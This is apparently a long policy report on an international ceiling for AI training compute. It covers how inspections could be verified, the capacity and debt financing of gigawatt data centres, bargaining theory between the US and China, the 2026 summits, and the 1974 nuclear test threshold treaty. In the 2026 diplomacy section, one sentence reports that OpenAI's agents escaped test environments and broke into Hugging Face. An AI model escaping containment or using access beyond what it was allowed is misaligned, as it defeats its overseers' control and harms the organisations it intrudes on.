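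Experience since 2024 supports this objection. If governments had begun when Scher and Thiergart published their estimates, and with the urgency the estimates assumed, the mechanisms expected to take less than two years to build would exist by now. Instead, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on the technology. Even when a treaty allows inspections, its members may not use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, but Scher points out that none has ever done so.

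Supporters can reply that inspections could begin before training runs reach the ceiling, just as reporting comes before the treaty limit in Aguirre's plan. An agreement could require inspectors to examine every run above 10^26 FLOP. They could practise on real training runs, and their mistakes would do little harm because every run would still be lawful. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a simple first step, in which developers announce large runs in advance and the companies that rent out chips check the announcement before providing the chips.

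Nuclear inspectors already monitor civilian activity routinely. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's main task as detecting in good time whether a country is diverting material from civilian use. The agency does not wait until a country is close to building a bomb. Panda and McKeon distinguish this from arms-control verification, in which states check one another's compliance with agreed limits. A compute ceiling would need some of each, because inspectors would watch companies' data centres on behalf of governments that do not trust one another.

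Governments also have reasons other than a ceiling to build parts of the system. Smuggling of AI chips undermines American export controls, and *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing them. Tamper-resistant hardware would help companies protect their models from theft. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

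Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and expect the same for AI. They advise preparing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. The United States and China could do some of this work together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, conclude that finding mechanisms both countries can trust and accept will take further research and testing. Each government would want to check that the other had not built a weakness into the secure processor, and it could hardly do that in the last few months before a training run reached the ceiling.

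The supporters' reply works only if the agreement requires inspections from the beginning. An agreement that sets a FLOP limit but leaves verification for later gives no one a reason to start building the verification system. Negotiators could instead set deadlines for verification, such as a chip count at every large site within one year and a trial re-run of one training run from each side within two. Those deadlines would apply even if no company was near the ceiling.

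## Investment records: gigawatt sites already financed

A ceiling on training compute can be higher than any training run so far has used and still be lower than what existing data centres could supply. Companies and their lenders have put tens of billions of dollars into single sites. They might fight a limit that kept them from using a whole site to train one model, or they might accept it because they could still earn money by using the same chips to serve customers.

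### The largest sites

Epoch AI estimates the size and cost of 99 AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The table covers the five with the most computing capacity now, plus Fairwater Wisconsin and Hyperion, which should overtake them. IT power is the electricity that the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

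| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents and IT power now | When complete | Cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000; 1,246 MW | 1,824,000; 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion | Early 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000; 824 MW | The same | $31.2 billion | November 2026 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000; 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | $39.3 billion so far | 2028 |
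| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000; 676 MW | – | – | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000; 636 MW | – | $24.1 billion so far | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 446,000; 369 MW | 4,528,000; 2,263 MW | $85.7 billion | May 2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | None | 5,240,000; 2,064 MW | $78.2 billion | End of 2029 |

Some of these sites were built quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI began clearing land in February 2025 and had about 110,000 processors running eight months later. At Abilene, construction began in May 2024, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two of eight buildings opened in November 2026. Each building adds about 127,000 H100-equivalents and costs $3.9 billion.

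Most of Fairwater Wisconsin has not been built yet. One building is operating, and in *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, Epoch AI expects a second in February 2027. Microsoft was levelling the ground for another nine in May 2026, and Epoch AI assumes they will take two years to build. Those nine account for $57.8 billion of the $85.7 billion.

Forecasts for unfinished sites change often. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but its *Meta Hyperion*, from November, forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records an October cut of almost 40 per cent to the planned capacity of a site in Cedar Rapids. Power is easier to estimate than chips, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that only about 80 per cent of its power figures will be within a factor of 1.4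 of the true value.

Published costs also cover different things. Quartz (2026) reports Meta's own figure of more than $50 billion for an enlarged, 5 GW Hyperion, while The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* puts the campus above $200 billion. Meta's figure is more than $10 billion per gigawatt, compared with Epoch AI's $38 billion, so Meta's probably leaves out the chips.

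### What a developer could train at one site

Suppose a developer uses 600,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. An H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the total is

600,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP

This is above the limit that Aguirre and Miotti proposed, and each of the five largest sites has more chips than that. The table shows the same calculation for sites that are operating or under construction.

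| Site and date | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Days to 10^27 | Days to 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, now | 1,019,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 29 | 287 |
| Colossus 2, now | 1,475,000 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 20 | 198 |
| Colossus 2, early 2027 | 1,824,000 | 5.6 × 10^27 | 16 | 160 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, May 2028 | 4,528,000 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 6 | 65 |
| Hyperion, end of 2028 | 2,836,000 | 8.7 × 10^27 | 10 | 103 |
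| Hyperion, end of 2029 | 5,240,000 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 6 | 56 |

Companies have therefore already built data centers that can train models far above a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. A developer using all of Colossus 2 could also exceed 10^28 FLOP in about 200 days, less than the 8.6 months that Epoch AI considers the longest useful run. At Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028, the same run would take about two months.

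A developer could not reach a ceiling of 10^29 at any one of these sites. Reaching it in 8.6 months would take 11.2 million H100-equivalents, which is all of Fairwater Wisconsin and Hyperion when complete, plus most of Colossus 2. These three sites belong to different companies. The fivefold growth trend would produce a model of that size in August 2029, before Meta finishes Hyperion. The sites now under construction fit the slower growth rates better.

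These are upper limits, because they assume a developer uses the whole site for one run. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use Colossus 2, and a tenant with a third of it would need about 20 months to reach 10^28 FLOP. Buildings on one campus may not share a network. Utilisation may also be lower. Denain and Wu (2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*) assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, though for chips with slower memory and connections than the H100. At 15 per cent, a run of 10^28 FLOP at Fairwater Wisconsin would take 172 days instead of 65, which is still well within the useful length.

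In a separate estimate, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, 225 runs total 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP a month, close to the 4.6 × 10^27 given by the method used here. The end-of-2027 date has since slipped by about five months.

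### Who has paid

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and rents them to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists the developer QTS as the site's builder and Microsoft as QTS's tenant, with OpenAI probably using Microsoft's chips. A ceiling would therefore affect companies that never train a frontier model themselves, and their lenders.

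Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from the spread of TPUs, will cover up to $29 billion of losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest. The other $4.5 billion is unprotected and last to be repaid, and investors demanded 8.5 per cent on it.

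Lenders also provided $15.2 billion to build five data centres. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack defaults. The first lease at Lake Mariner, one of the five, runs for ten years.

SpaceX has made a similar arrangement on its own credit. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) describes a lease that SpaceX disclosed on 4 December. SpaceX pays 15 per cent of the cost of each batch of chips before the lessor buys it, about $7.7 billion in all, and the rest in 19 quarterly instalments over four and three-quarter years, with interest of about 8.28 per cent. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports terms of four and a half to four and three-quarter years on comparable loans, with interest rates that depended mostly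 on who backed the debt. A loan backed by a contract with Meta cost 7 per cent, while the developer Fermi paid up to 16.9 per cent. *SpaceX secures $40B in financing for GPUs* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk warned that debt markets had closed to most AI companies when SpaceX announced the first $40 billion of its financing in October.

Even the largest technology companies now borrow to build. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion of cash in the quarter to September 2026, but it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for the buildout by October. The Federal Reserve counts over $3 trillion more in leases and guarantees that the companies do not record as debt. Pension funds and insurers are among the lenders.

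Much of the money companies have raised is still unspent. Anthropic's lenders release their money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, and expect to have paid out $24 billion by summer 2027. SpaceX's lessor buys in batches, and most of Fairwater Wisconsin has not yet been built. A ceiling adopted in early 2027 would be early enough to change some of these purchases.

### How developers divide their compute

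The loss from a ceiling depends on how much of a developer's compute goes into the largest training runs. Available estimates suggest this share is small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research, which includes training, and serving customers. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses reported 2025 figures of $4.1 billion for training models out of $9.7 billion in total expenses, or 42 per cent, although the total includes salaries.

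Denain and Wu then estimate how much of the research spending pays for final training runs, the ones that produce released models. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public, and they spent 22.6 and 12.3 per cent of it on final runs. Developers spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

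Together, these figures imply that final runs take about 5 per cent of a company's compute spending at OpenAI's ratio and 11 per cent at MiniMax's. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's even split from 2025 to ratios from other years and companies. Final runs also account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

The share is higher while a large run is in progress. The 100,000 Blackwell chips that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-6 Astra have about as much computing power as 250,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the run would have used about a seventh of that capacity.

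*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives made-up examples of how a company might report its use of compute. In one, 64 per cent goes to research that makes models more capable and 19 per cent to serving customers. In another, for a company that has agreed to slow down, the shares are 20 and 51 per cent. The first example gives research a larger share than OpenAI's reported half, so anyone using it to estimate losses would get too high a figure.

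### What a ceiling would strand

A stranded asset is an investment that loses its value early because rules or markets have changed. The six sites with a cost in the first table total about $317 billion, using the cost so far where there is no final figure. If a ceiling idled the share of compute meant for final training runs, the loss would be about $16 billion at OpenAI's ratio and $36 billion at MiniMax's. If all research compute became worthless, the loss would be about $158 billion.

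Even $16 billion is probably too high an estimate for a ceiling above today's runs, since developers could keep training models up to the limit and rent out any spare chips. The $158 billion figure is based on the assumption that research pays only if it leads to ever larger models. That is implausible because developers made so much progress in 2025 and 2026 without much larger runs.

Owners and lenders still have reasons to resist a ceiling. Lenders are relying on developers' future revenue. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced $50 billion of investment in infrastructure, and customers have since paid for a rapid series of better models. If a ceiling slowed revenue growth, a developer might be unable to pay its rent even if every chip were in use. Epoch AI notes that lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a change in regulation.

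The chips are also poor security for a loan. Patrick Feeley argues in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (2026) that they lose most of their value quickly and that the US government will eventually bear the risk. This is one commentator's opinion, but if pension funds and insurers stood to lose money, politicians would have a reason to listen to the owners.

The sites may still keep most of their value because customers want more compute than developers can supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in April. Chip rental prices rose about 30 per cent in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

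Epoch AI also reports the best example of a site being put to a new use. xAI built Colossus 1, one of the world's largest training sites, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then agreed to rent all of that site and part of Colossus 2 to a competitor, Anthropic, because the rent was worth more than keeping them for itself. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, which is more than it spent on compute in all of 2025.

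But the deal took place in a very tight market. If all developers moved their research compute to serving customers at the same time, the compute available to customers would roughly double and rents would fall. A high ceiling would not cause a shift on that scale, because most research consists of experiments far below the limit. For a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP, the direct loss therefore looks small compared with the cost of the sites, and the larger risk for lenders is slower revenue growth. The size of the slowdown depends on how much more customers would have paid for models above the ceiling, which is hard to know before anyone trains one.

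The same figures weaken the claim that such a ceiling is symbolic. Companies are paying for sites where they could train models with well over 10^28 FLOP by 2028, so the ceiling would block runs they could otherwise do. But they may never have planned to devote a whole site to one run, given how little of their compute now goes to final training runs. An owner that used its chips to serve customers during a limit could also switch them to a huge run soon after it ended, a problem known as compute overhang.

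### Phase-in, compensation and disclosure

Governments could reduce the owners' losses by exempting existing chips until their leases end. For a batch that SpaceX receives in mid-2027, the last payment would be due in early 2032, and some building leases run into the late 2030s. On the earlier projections, training runs reach 10^28 FLOP between 2028 and 2031. An exemption until early 2032 would therefore let the largest sites exceed the ceiling for at least a year, and perhaps four.

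A better phase-in would fix the ceiling now and apply it to every site from the start. Since no run has reached 10^28, owners would have a year or more of warning. Microsoft could equip the nine unfinished buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin to serve customers rather than train models. Lenders could charge for the new risk on money they had not yet released.

A government could also compensate companies without covering the full cost of a site. At 5 to 11 per cent of the cost, payments for Fairwater Wisconsin would come to between $4 billion and $10 billion. Companies might build more in the hope of being paid for it, so the government would have to count only spending before a date already past. It could instead copy Broadcom's promise to Anthropic's lenders and cover part of a loan only if the borrower defaulted. That would cost nothing if the sites kept their value, but officials would have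 to decide whether the ceiling or ordinary competition had caused a default.

Either kind of payment requires better information, some of which companies already disclose under rules that protect investors. SpaceX gave the number of chips at Colossus 2 in the prospectus for its share sale. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings. But SpaceX's December filing does not name the sites that will house $51.3 billion of chips.

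Dean and Larsen want developers to publish how they divide their compute every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor, and to move the figures into their financial reports, where false statements carry legal liability. They think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) mainly argues that almost any limit short of switching chips off needs such reports, because a company could otherwise break the rule on hardware nobody was watching.

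For a training ceiling, the reports would have to show more than how compute is divided between research and customers. Lenders would also need to know how much of a borrower's compute went into its largest runs, and at which sites. They could then distinguish a borrower that depends on ever larger models from one that could pay its rent by serving the models it already has.

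## Bargaining theory and the diplomacy of 2026: is a high ceiling easier to agree?

The owners of large data centres can lobby against a ceiling, but an international one depends on rival governments, above all those of the United States and China. Some political science research on when rivals accept limits suggests that governments would sign a high ceiling more readily than a freeze. It also suggests that the room left under a high ceiling postpones the hardest problems and may give governments a reason to delay signing.

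### Cheap to sign

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states usually comply with treaties because most treaties require little of them. They were answering scholars they call the managerial school, who had found that compliance was generally good even though states rarely punished violations. Downs and colleagues accept this finding but question what can be concluded from it. A school orchestra that rehearses less may still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music, and states can likewise choose treaties that are easy to keep.

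They define the depth of a treaty as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty brings larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each country would respond to a violation by abandoning the deal for two periods. Even if each threatened to abandon it permanently, they could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

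The same reasoning applies to two states considering a compute limit. The payoffs in the table are invented and show what a state gets each year compared with having no agreement.

| | High ceiling, before runs reach it | High ceiling, after runs reach it | Freeze at today's frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states comply | 0 | 3 each | 4 each |
| One state exceeds the limit alone | – | 7 | 14 |
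| The other state, in that case | – | −4 | −10 |
| Both states exceed it | – | 0 | 0 |

Once training runs reach the high ceiling, a state that exceeds it alone gets 7 instead of 3, a gain of 4. If the other state then abandons the agreement, the cheater loses 3 a year, so two years of collapse are enough to deter it. Under a freeze, the cheater gains 10 and loses 4 a year, so deterring it takes three years of collapse.

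Until training runs reach a high ceiling, governments give up nothing by signing and nobody has a reason to cheat. This supports the claim that a high ceiling is easier to agree on, but also the criticism that it is symbolic, because the agreement doesn't yet change what anyone does. As runs grow, the same ceiling starts to restrict them. Governments that signed because they gave up nothing will then have a reason to cheat, and they may not have prepared any punishment for cheating.

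Downs and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate what states would have done without a treaty. One is to assume they would have carried on as they were when they signed, and by that measure a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP has no depth. The other is to extend the earlier trend. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra, they would reach 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP by September 2029, so the ceiling would cut them by a factor of 11. If they grew only 1.7-fold a year, they would still be below the ceiling on that date.

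Governments that look ahead will consider a ceiling's drawbacks even if it does not bind for three years. Delay makes both the drawbacks and the benefits matter less today, so it does not make a limit worth signing if the limit will not be worth having when it takes effect. Delay helps if officials care less about future drawbacks than about future benefits, perhaps because their successors will have to deal with the companies, or if people use the time to adapt their investments or develop ways to verify compliance.

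### Reasons to hold out

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) describes two problems that states face in sequence. They first have to choose one of many agreements that would leave both sides better off, and then they have to enforce it. They disagree about which agreement is best, and each can bluff about the least it would accept.

Earlier theorists argued that states cooperate more easily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, since a cheater then has more to lose. Fearon agrees that this expectation makes an agreement easier to enforce, but shows that it can also make states bargain harder. They will live with the terms for longer, so they are willing to hold out longer for better ones.

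Suppose two versions of a ceiling would split a yearly gain of 6 between the states, one as 4 and 2 and the other as 2 and 4. The versions might differ in the number of FLOP, the counting rule or the sites open to inspection. A state offered 2 can refuse for a year and hope its rival concedes. If the agreement would end three years from now regardless of when they signed it, refusing is worthwhile only if the rival has more than a 50 per cent chance of conceding. If it would end in 21 years, any chance above 5 per cent is enough.

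That calculation assumes that a state loses 2 from a year without an agreement. Under a high ceiling, that loss is zero as long as runs remain below the limit, because the agreement would not have restrained anyone that year. A state can therefore hold out for better terms until runs approach the limit, even if it has little hope of getting them. Each year of waiting does delay the work of building verification.

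A short agreement, or one with frequent reviews, gives states less reason to hold out for better terms. It also gives them less reason to comply, since a cheater risks losing fewer years of cooperation. The review clauses in Aguirre's and Miotti's plans might make a first agreement easier to reach, but governments would have to return to the same argument later.

The two governments would probably disagree about where to set the limit, because the United States would have reason to want a higher one than China. American companies have trained the largest known models, so a limit slightly above China's largest run would stop them while leaving Chinese developers room to grow. A very distant ceiling might reduce the conflict, because neither government could be sure who would be ahead when runs reached it. But runs may reach 10^28 FLOP in 2028, when the United States can reasonably expect still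 to be ahead.

### What inspectors would learn

Both sides in an arms race would save money by agreeing to stop, yet such agreements are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the risks of inspection help explain why. A state could ease fears of cheating by letting inspectors in to confirm its compliance, but the inspectors may also learn how to attack it or where its forces are weak. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

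Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the construction of large warships, which governments could monitor through espionage.

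Downs and colleagues give a less favourable account of the naval limits. They cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, though the limit was 33,000. Governments could count ships more easily than weigh them, and chips are likewise easier to count than the FLOP used to train one model.

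Coe and Vaynman also derive the condition for an agreement without inspectors:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is the agreement's total value to both states, which the monitoring state can use to reward compliance. W is what the other state could expect from a conflict after secretly arming, and V is what it gets if the agreement collapses. A secret effort costs k per period and has a chance λ of succeeding in each. If it has not succeeded, the monitoring state's spies and satellites have a chance τ of noticing it. δ is the weight states give to the next period's payoffs. The left side is the reward a cheater risks losing, and the right side is what it hopes to gain.

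A high ceiling helps by making λ small. Suppose S is 60, W − V is 120, k is 1, δ is 0.9 and τ is 0.2. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^28 FLOP, so λ is roughly one eighth a year. The left side is then 16.2 and the right side 12.5, so the agreement holds. If the site needed only two years, λ would be one half, the left side would be 32.4 and the right side 53, and cheating would be the better choice. The numbers are again invented, but they show why the time needed to break a limit matters as much as the chance of catching the cheater.

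The largest declared sites are a harder case, because inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing. In the payoff example, suppose that the secrets exposed by inspections reduce each state's payoff by 2 a year. Compliance is then worth 1 a year instead of 3, while the gain from cheating is still 4. Deterring cheating then requires the agreement to collapse for more than four years instead of two. If the reduction were more than 3 a year, both states would be better off without an agreement.

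Light monitoring might be enough at first, but as training runs approached the limit, governments would have to accept closer inspection or trust each other more. A ceiling of 10^29 FLOP would postpone that choice longer than a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP.

### Whether a shallow agreement can grow

The managerial school is more hopeful about starting with a modest agreement. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two of its leading members, thought that most treaty violations came from vague texts, limited administrative capacity or unexpected changes rather than deliberate cheating. They recommended consultation, technical help and more transparency. By that reasoning, even a ceiling that constrains nobody could be worth signing, because officials would start running a chip registry and settling disputes together before much depended on the outcome.

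World trade and European integration are the best evidence that cooperation can deepen. Downs and colleagues accept both examples but point out that enforcement grew at the same time. Until the 1990s, trade rules let a country veto a ruling against itself, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much lower trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization, where rulings and retaliation go ahead unless every member objects. European governments similarly strengthened their common court as they took on more obligations.

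A compute ceiling would be harder to enforce in this way. A country can answer an illegal tariff at once with its own, but if a leading country trained a model above the ceiling, a country that was behind might need years to train one as large. Its threat to abandon the agreement would therefore deter the leader less than the payoffs above suggest. The country that was behind would need some other response, perhaps involving trade or minerals, and negotiators would do better to agree on one before the limit started to bind.

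On the other hand, a ceiling becomes more restrictive over time without further negotiation. Trade ministers had to agree to each new round of cuts, whereas a compute limit stays in force until governments change it or leave the agreement. A company that wanted relief would have to persuade its government to act.

### The diplomacy of 2026

In September 2026, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's leader, Dario Amodei, called for pacing frontier AI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, traces their appeal to a series of incidents with misaligned AI agents. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes new commitments from the leaders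 of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Their support for slowing down makes an agreement easier to imagine, but it does not show that they would accept a ceiling far above today's largest models more readily than one close to them.

President Trump was less willing. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that when Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, Trump said he intended to leave advanced AI regulation "exactly where it is". He named the Department of Justice as the main safeguard. Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

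The two governments did agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) confirms. A White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits. The dialogue is about AI in general, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

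Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI and warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi again asked for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

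The clearest result concerned military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

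The published results of the two summits include no limit on training compute, high or low. Officials may have discussed one privately or in other forums. The compute thresholds that governments are known to have adopted trigger reporting requirements, not bans.

These results fit the argument that states first agree on measures that require them to give up little. An incident channel does not slow either country down. Bessent said the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said American developers needed to keep their technological lead.

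But the summits did not test whether a high ceiling is easier to agree than a freeze, since there is no report that either president considered a high ceiling. Trump objected to global rules as such, and a higher FLOP limit would not answer that objection. Even if a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP left today's development unchanged, he could object that it would let an international agreement restrict American companies two years later.

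Xi's position is also hard to interpret. A country that is behind has reason to favour limits that would restrain the leader first, so his appeals for control fit China's interests in the bargaining example, but they also fit a sincere concern about safety. A general statement commits China to little, and it does not show which ceiling or inspections Xi would accept.

Export controls complicate any bargain. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The United States could offer to relax these controls in return for a ceiling, but more chips would help China reach the ceiling sooner. A chip registry would also be awkward, because China would have to reveal to the government trying to restrict its supply how much computing power it had, including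 any smuggled chips.

### Whether the United States can afford restraint

Parrack assumes the safety case for pacing and asks how much pacing would harm American national security. He concludes that the harm looks tolerable because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He considers that a better advantage than the American research lead of a few months, which China could erase by stealing or copying models.

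He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. If so, research speed would grow roughly with the square root of compute. An American company could then spend twice as much compute on research as its rival, work about 1.4 times as fast, and use its remaining compute for safety, security and customers.

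The United States could also run more AI systems than China across its economy and armed forces. If China used half its compute for research and American companies together used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China. If three American companies each used as much compute for research as all of China, the ratio would fall only to 15.

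Pacing might not slow progress much. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models from foreign spies. But the inspections needed for an international ceiling could make that protection harder. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between openness and security.

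His argument applies only partly to a training ceiling. He has in mind measures such as a cap on research compute, which the United States could choose by itself and keep above China's spending. A common ceiling would set the same maximum model size for both countries, so extra chips would no longer let American companies train a larger model, though they would still let them run more experiments and have more capacity to serve customers.

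A common ceiling would also bind the United States first. If the largest American training run is 3.5 times the size of China's, and runs in both countries grow fivefold a year, Chinese developers would reach the limit about nine months after American ones. With 2.5-fold growth, the gap would be about 16 months. During that time, only American companies would have to hold back, and their lead in model size would disappear. If the United States lost 5 a year during this period, in the units of the earlier example, and gained 3 a year from the agreement once China reached the ceiling, it would recover its losses about 16 months later with fivefold growth and 27 months later with 2.5-fold growth.

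Parrack himself raises the possibility that China could pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. This is a serious weakness in the nine-to-one figure. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each used 7 to 10 per cent of the world's AI compute on average at the end of 2025. If the United States and China owned all of that compute in a nine-to-one ratio, China would have a tenth of it, which would be enough for a national project to match one of these companies.

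Parrack also considers the objection that export controls could fail. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is probably many years behind, and says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200s they can buy with a licence. But if China's compute doubled relative to America's every year, America's nine-to-one advantage would be gone in a little over three years. A ceiling of 10^28 FLOP might only just have started to bind by then, so American negotiators cannot assume that their country will still have a large enough lead to accept restraint when it begins.

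Making the ceiling acceptable to the United States also conflicts with making it attractive to China. If American companies kept nine times the compute for experiments, customers and military uses, Chinese officials might see a limit on model size as a way to keep the United States ahead. They could still sign if they feared losing control of AI more than falling behind, or if the United States offered them something else, such as chips. Parrack's argument may persuade Washington that it can accept a ceiling, but the same argument gives Beijing a reason to ask for more in return.

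## Case history: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit

In Moscow in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union more or less faced a choice between a high limit on nuclear tests and a complete ban. President Nixon would not agree to end testing, but on 3 July he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground tests above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. Both countries observed the limit from 31 March 1976, although the treaty entered into force only on 11 December 1990.

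The limit was lower than the largest tests of the time, so it was not strictly a high ceiling. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, counts seven American and 18 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973. But Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, adds that both countries had by then essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads. The limit still allowed most of what their designers wanted to do, and in that respect it resembles a compute ceiling that allows current AI work to continue.

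### How the negotiators arrived at 150

A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the United States and the Soviet Union tested underground. In March 1974, two American officials, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, compared three possible limits for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*. Depending on the rock, the lowest would have allowed explosions of 2 to 20 kilotons, and the middle one 5 to 50. The highest would have allowed about 140 kilotons in hard rock, and they warned that it would be "an international laughing matter" unless the parties also committed to lowering it.

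Lodal and Sonnenfeldt nevertheless advised Kissinger that, if he had political reasons to raise the subject, he should propose either a very high limit or no number at all. They called the treaty they were recommending "essentially a cosmetic agreement". The Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Secretary's office and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all saw a limit as a step toward a full ban, but would oppose a high one much less strongly.

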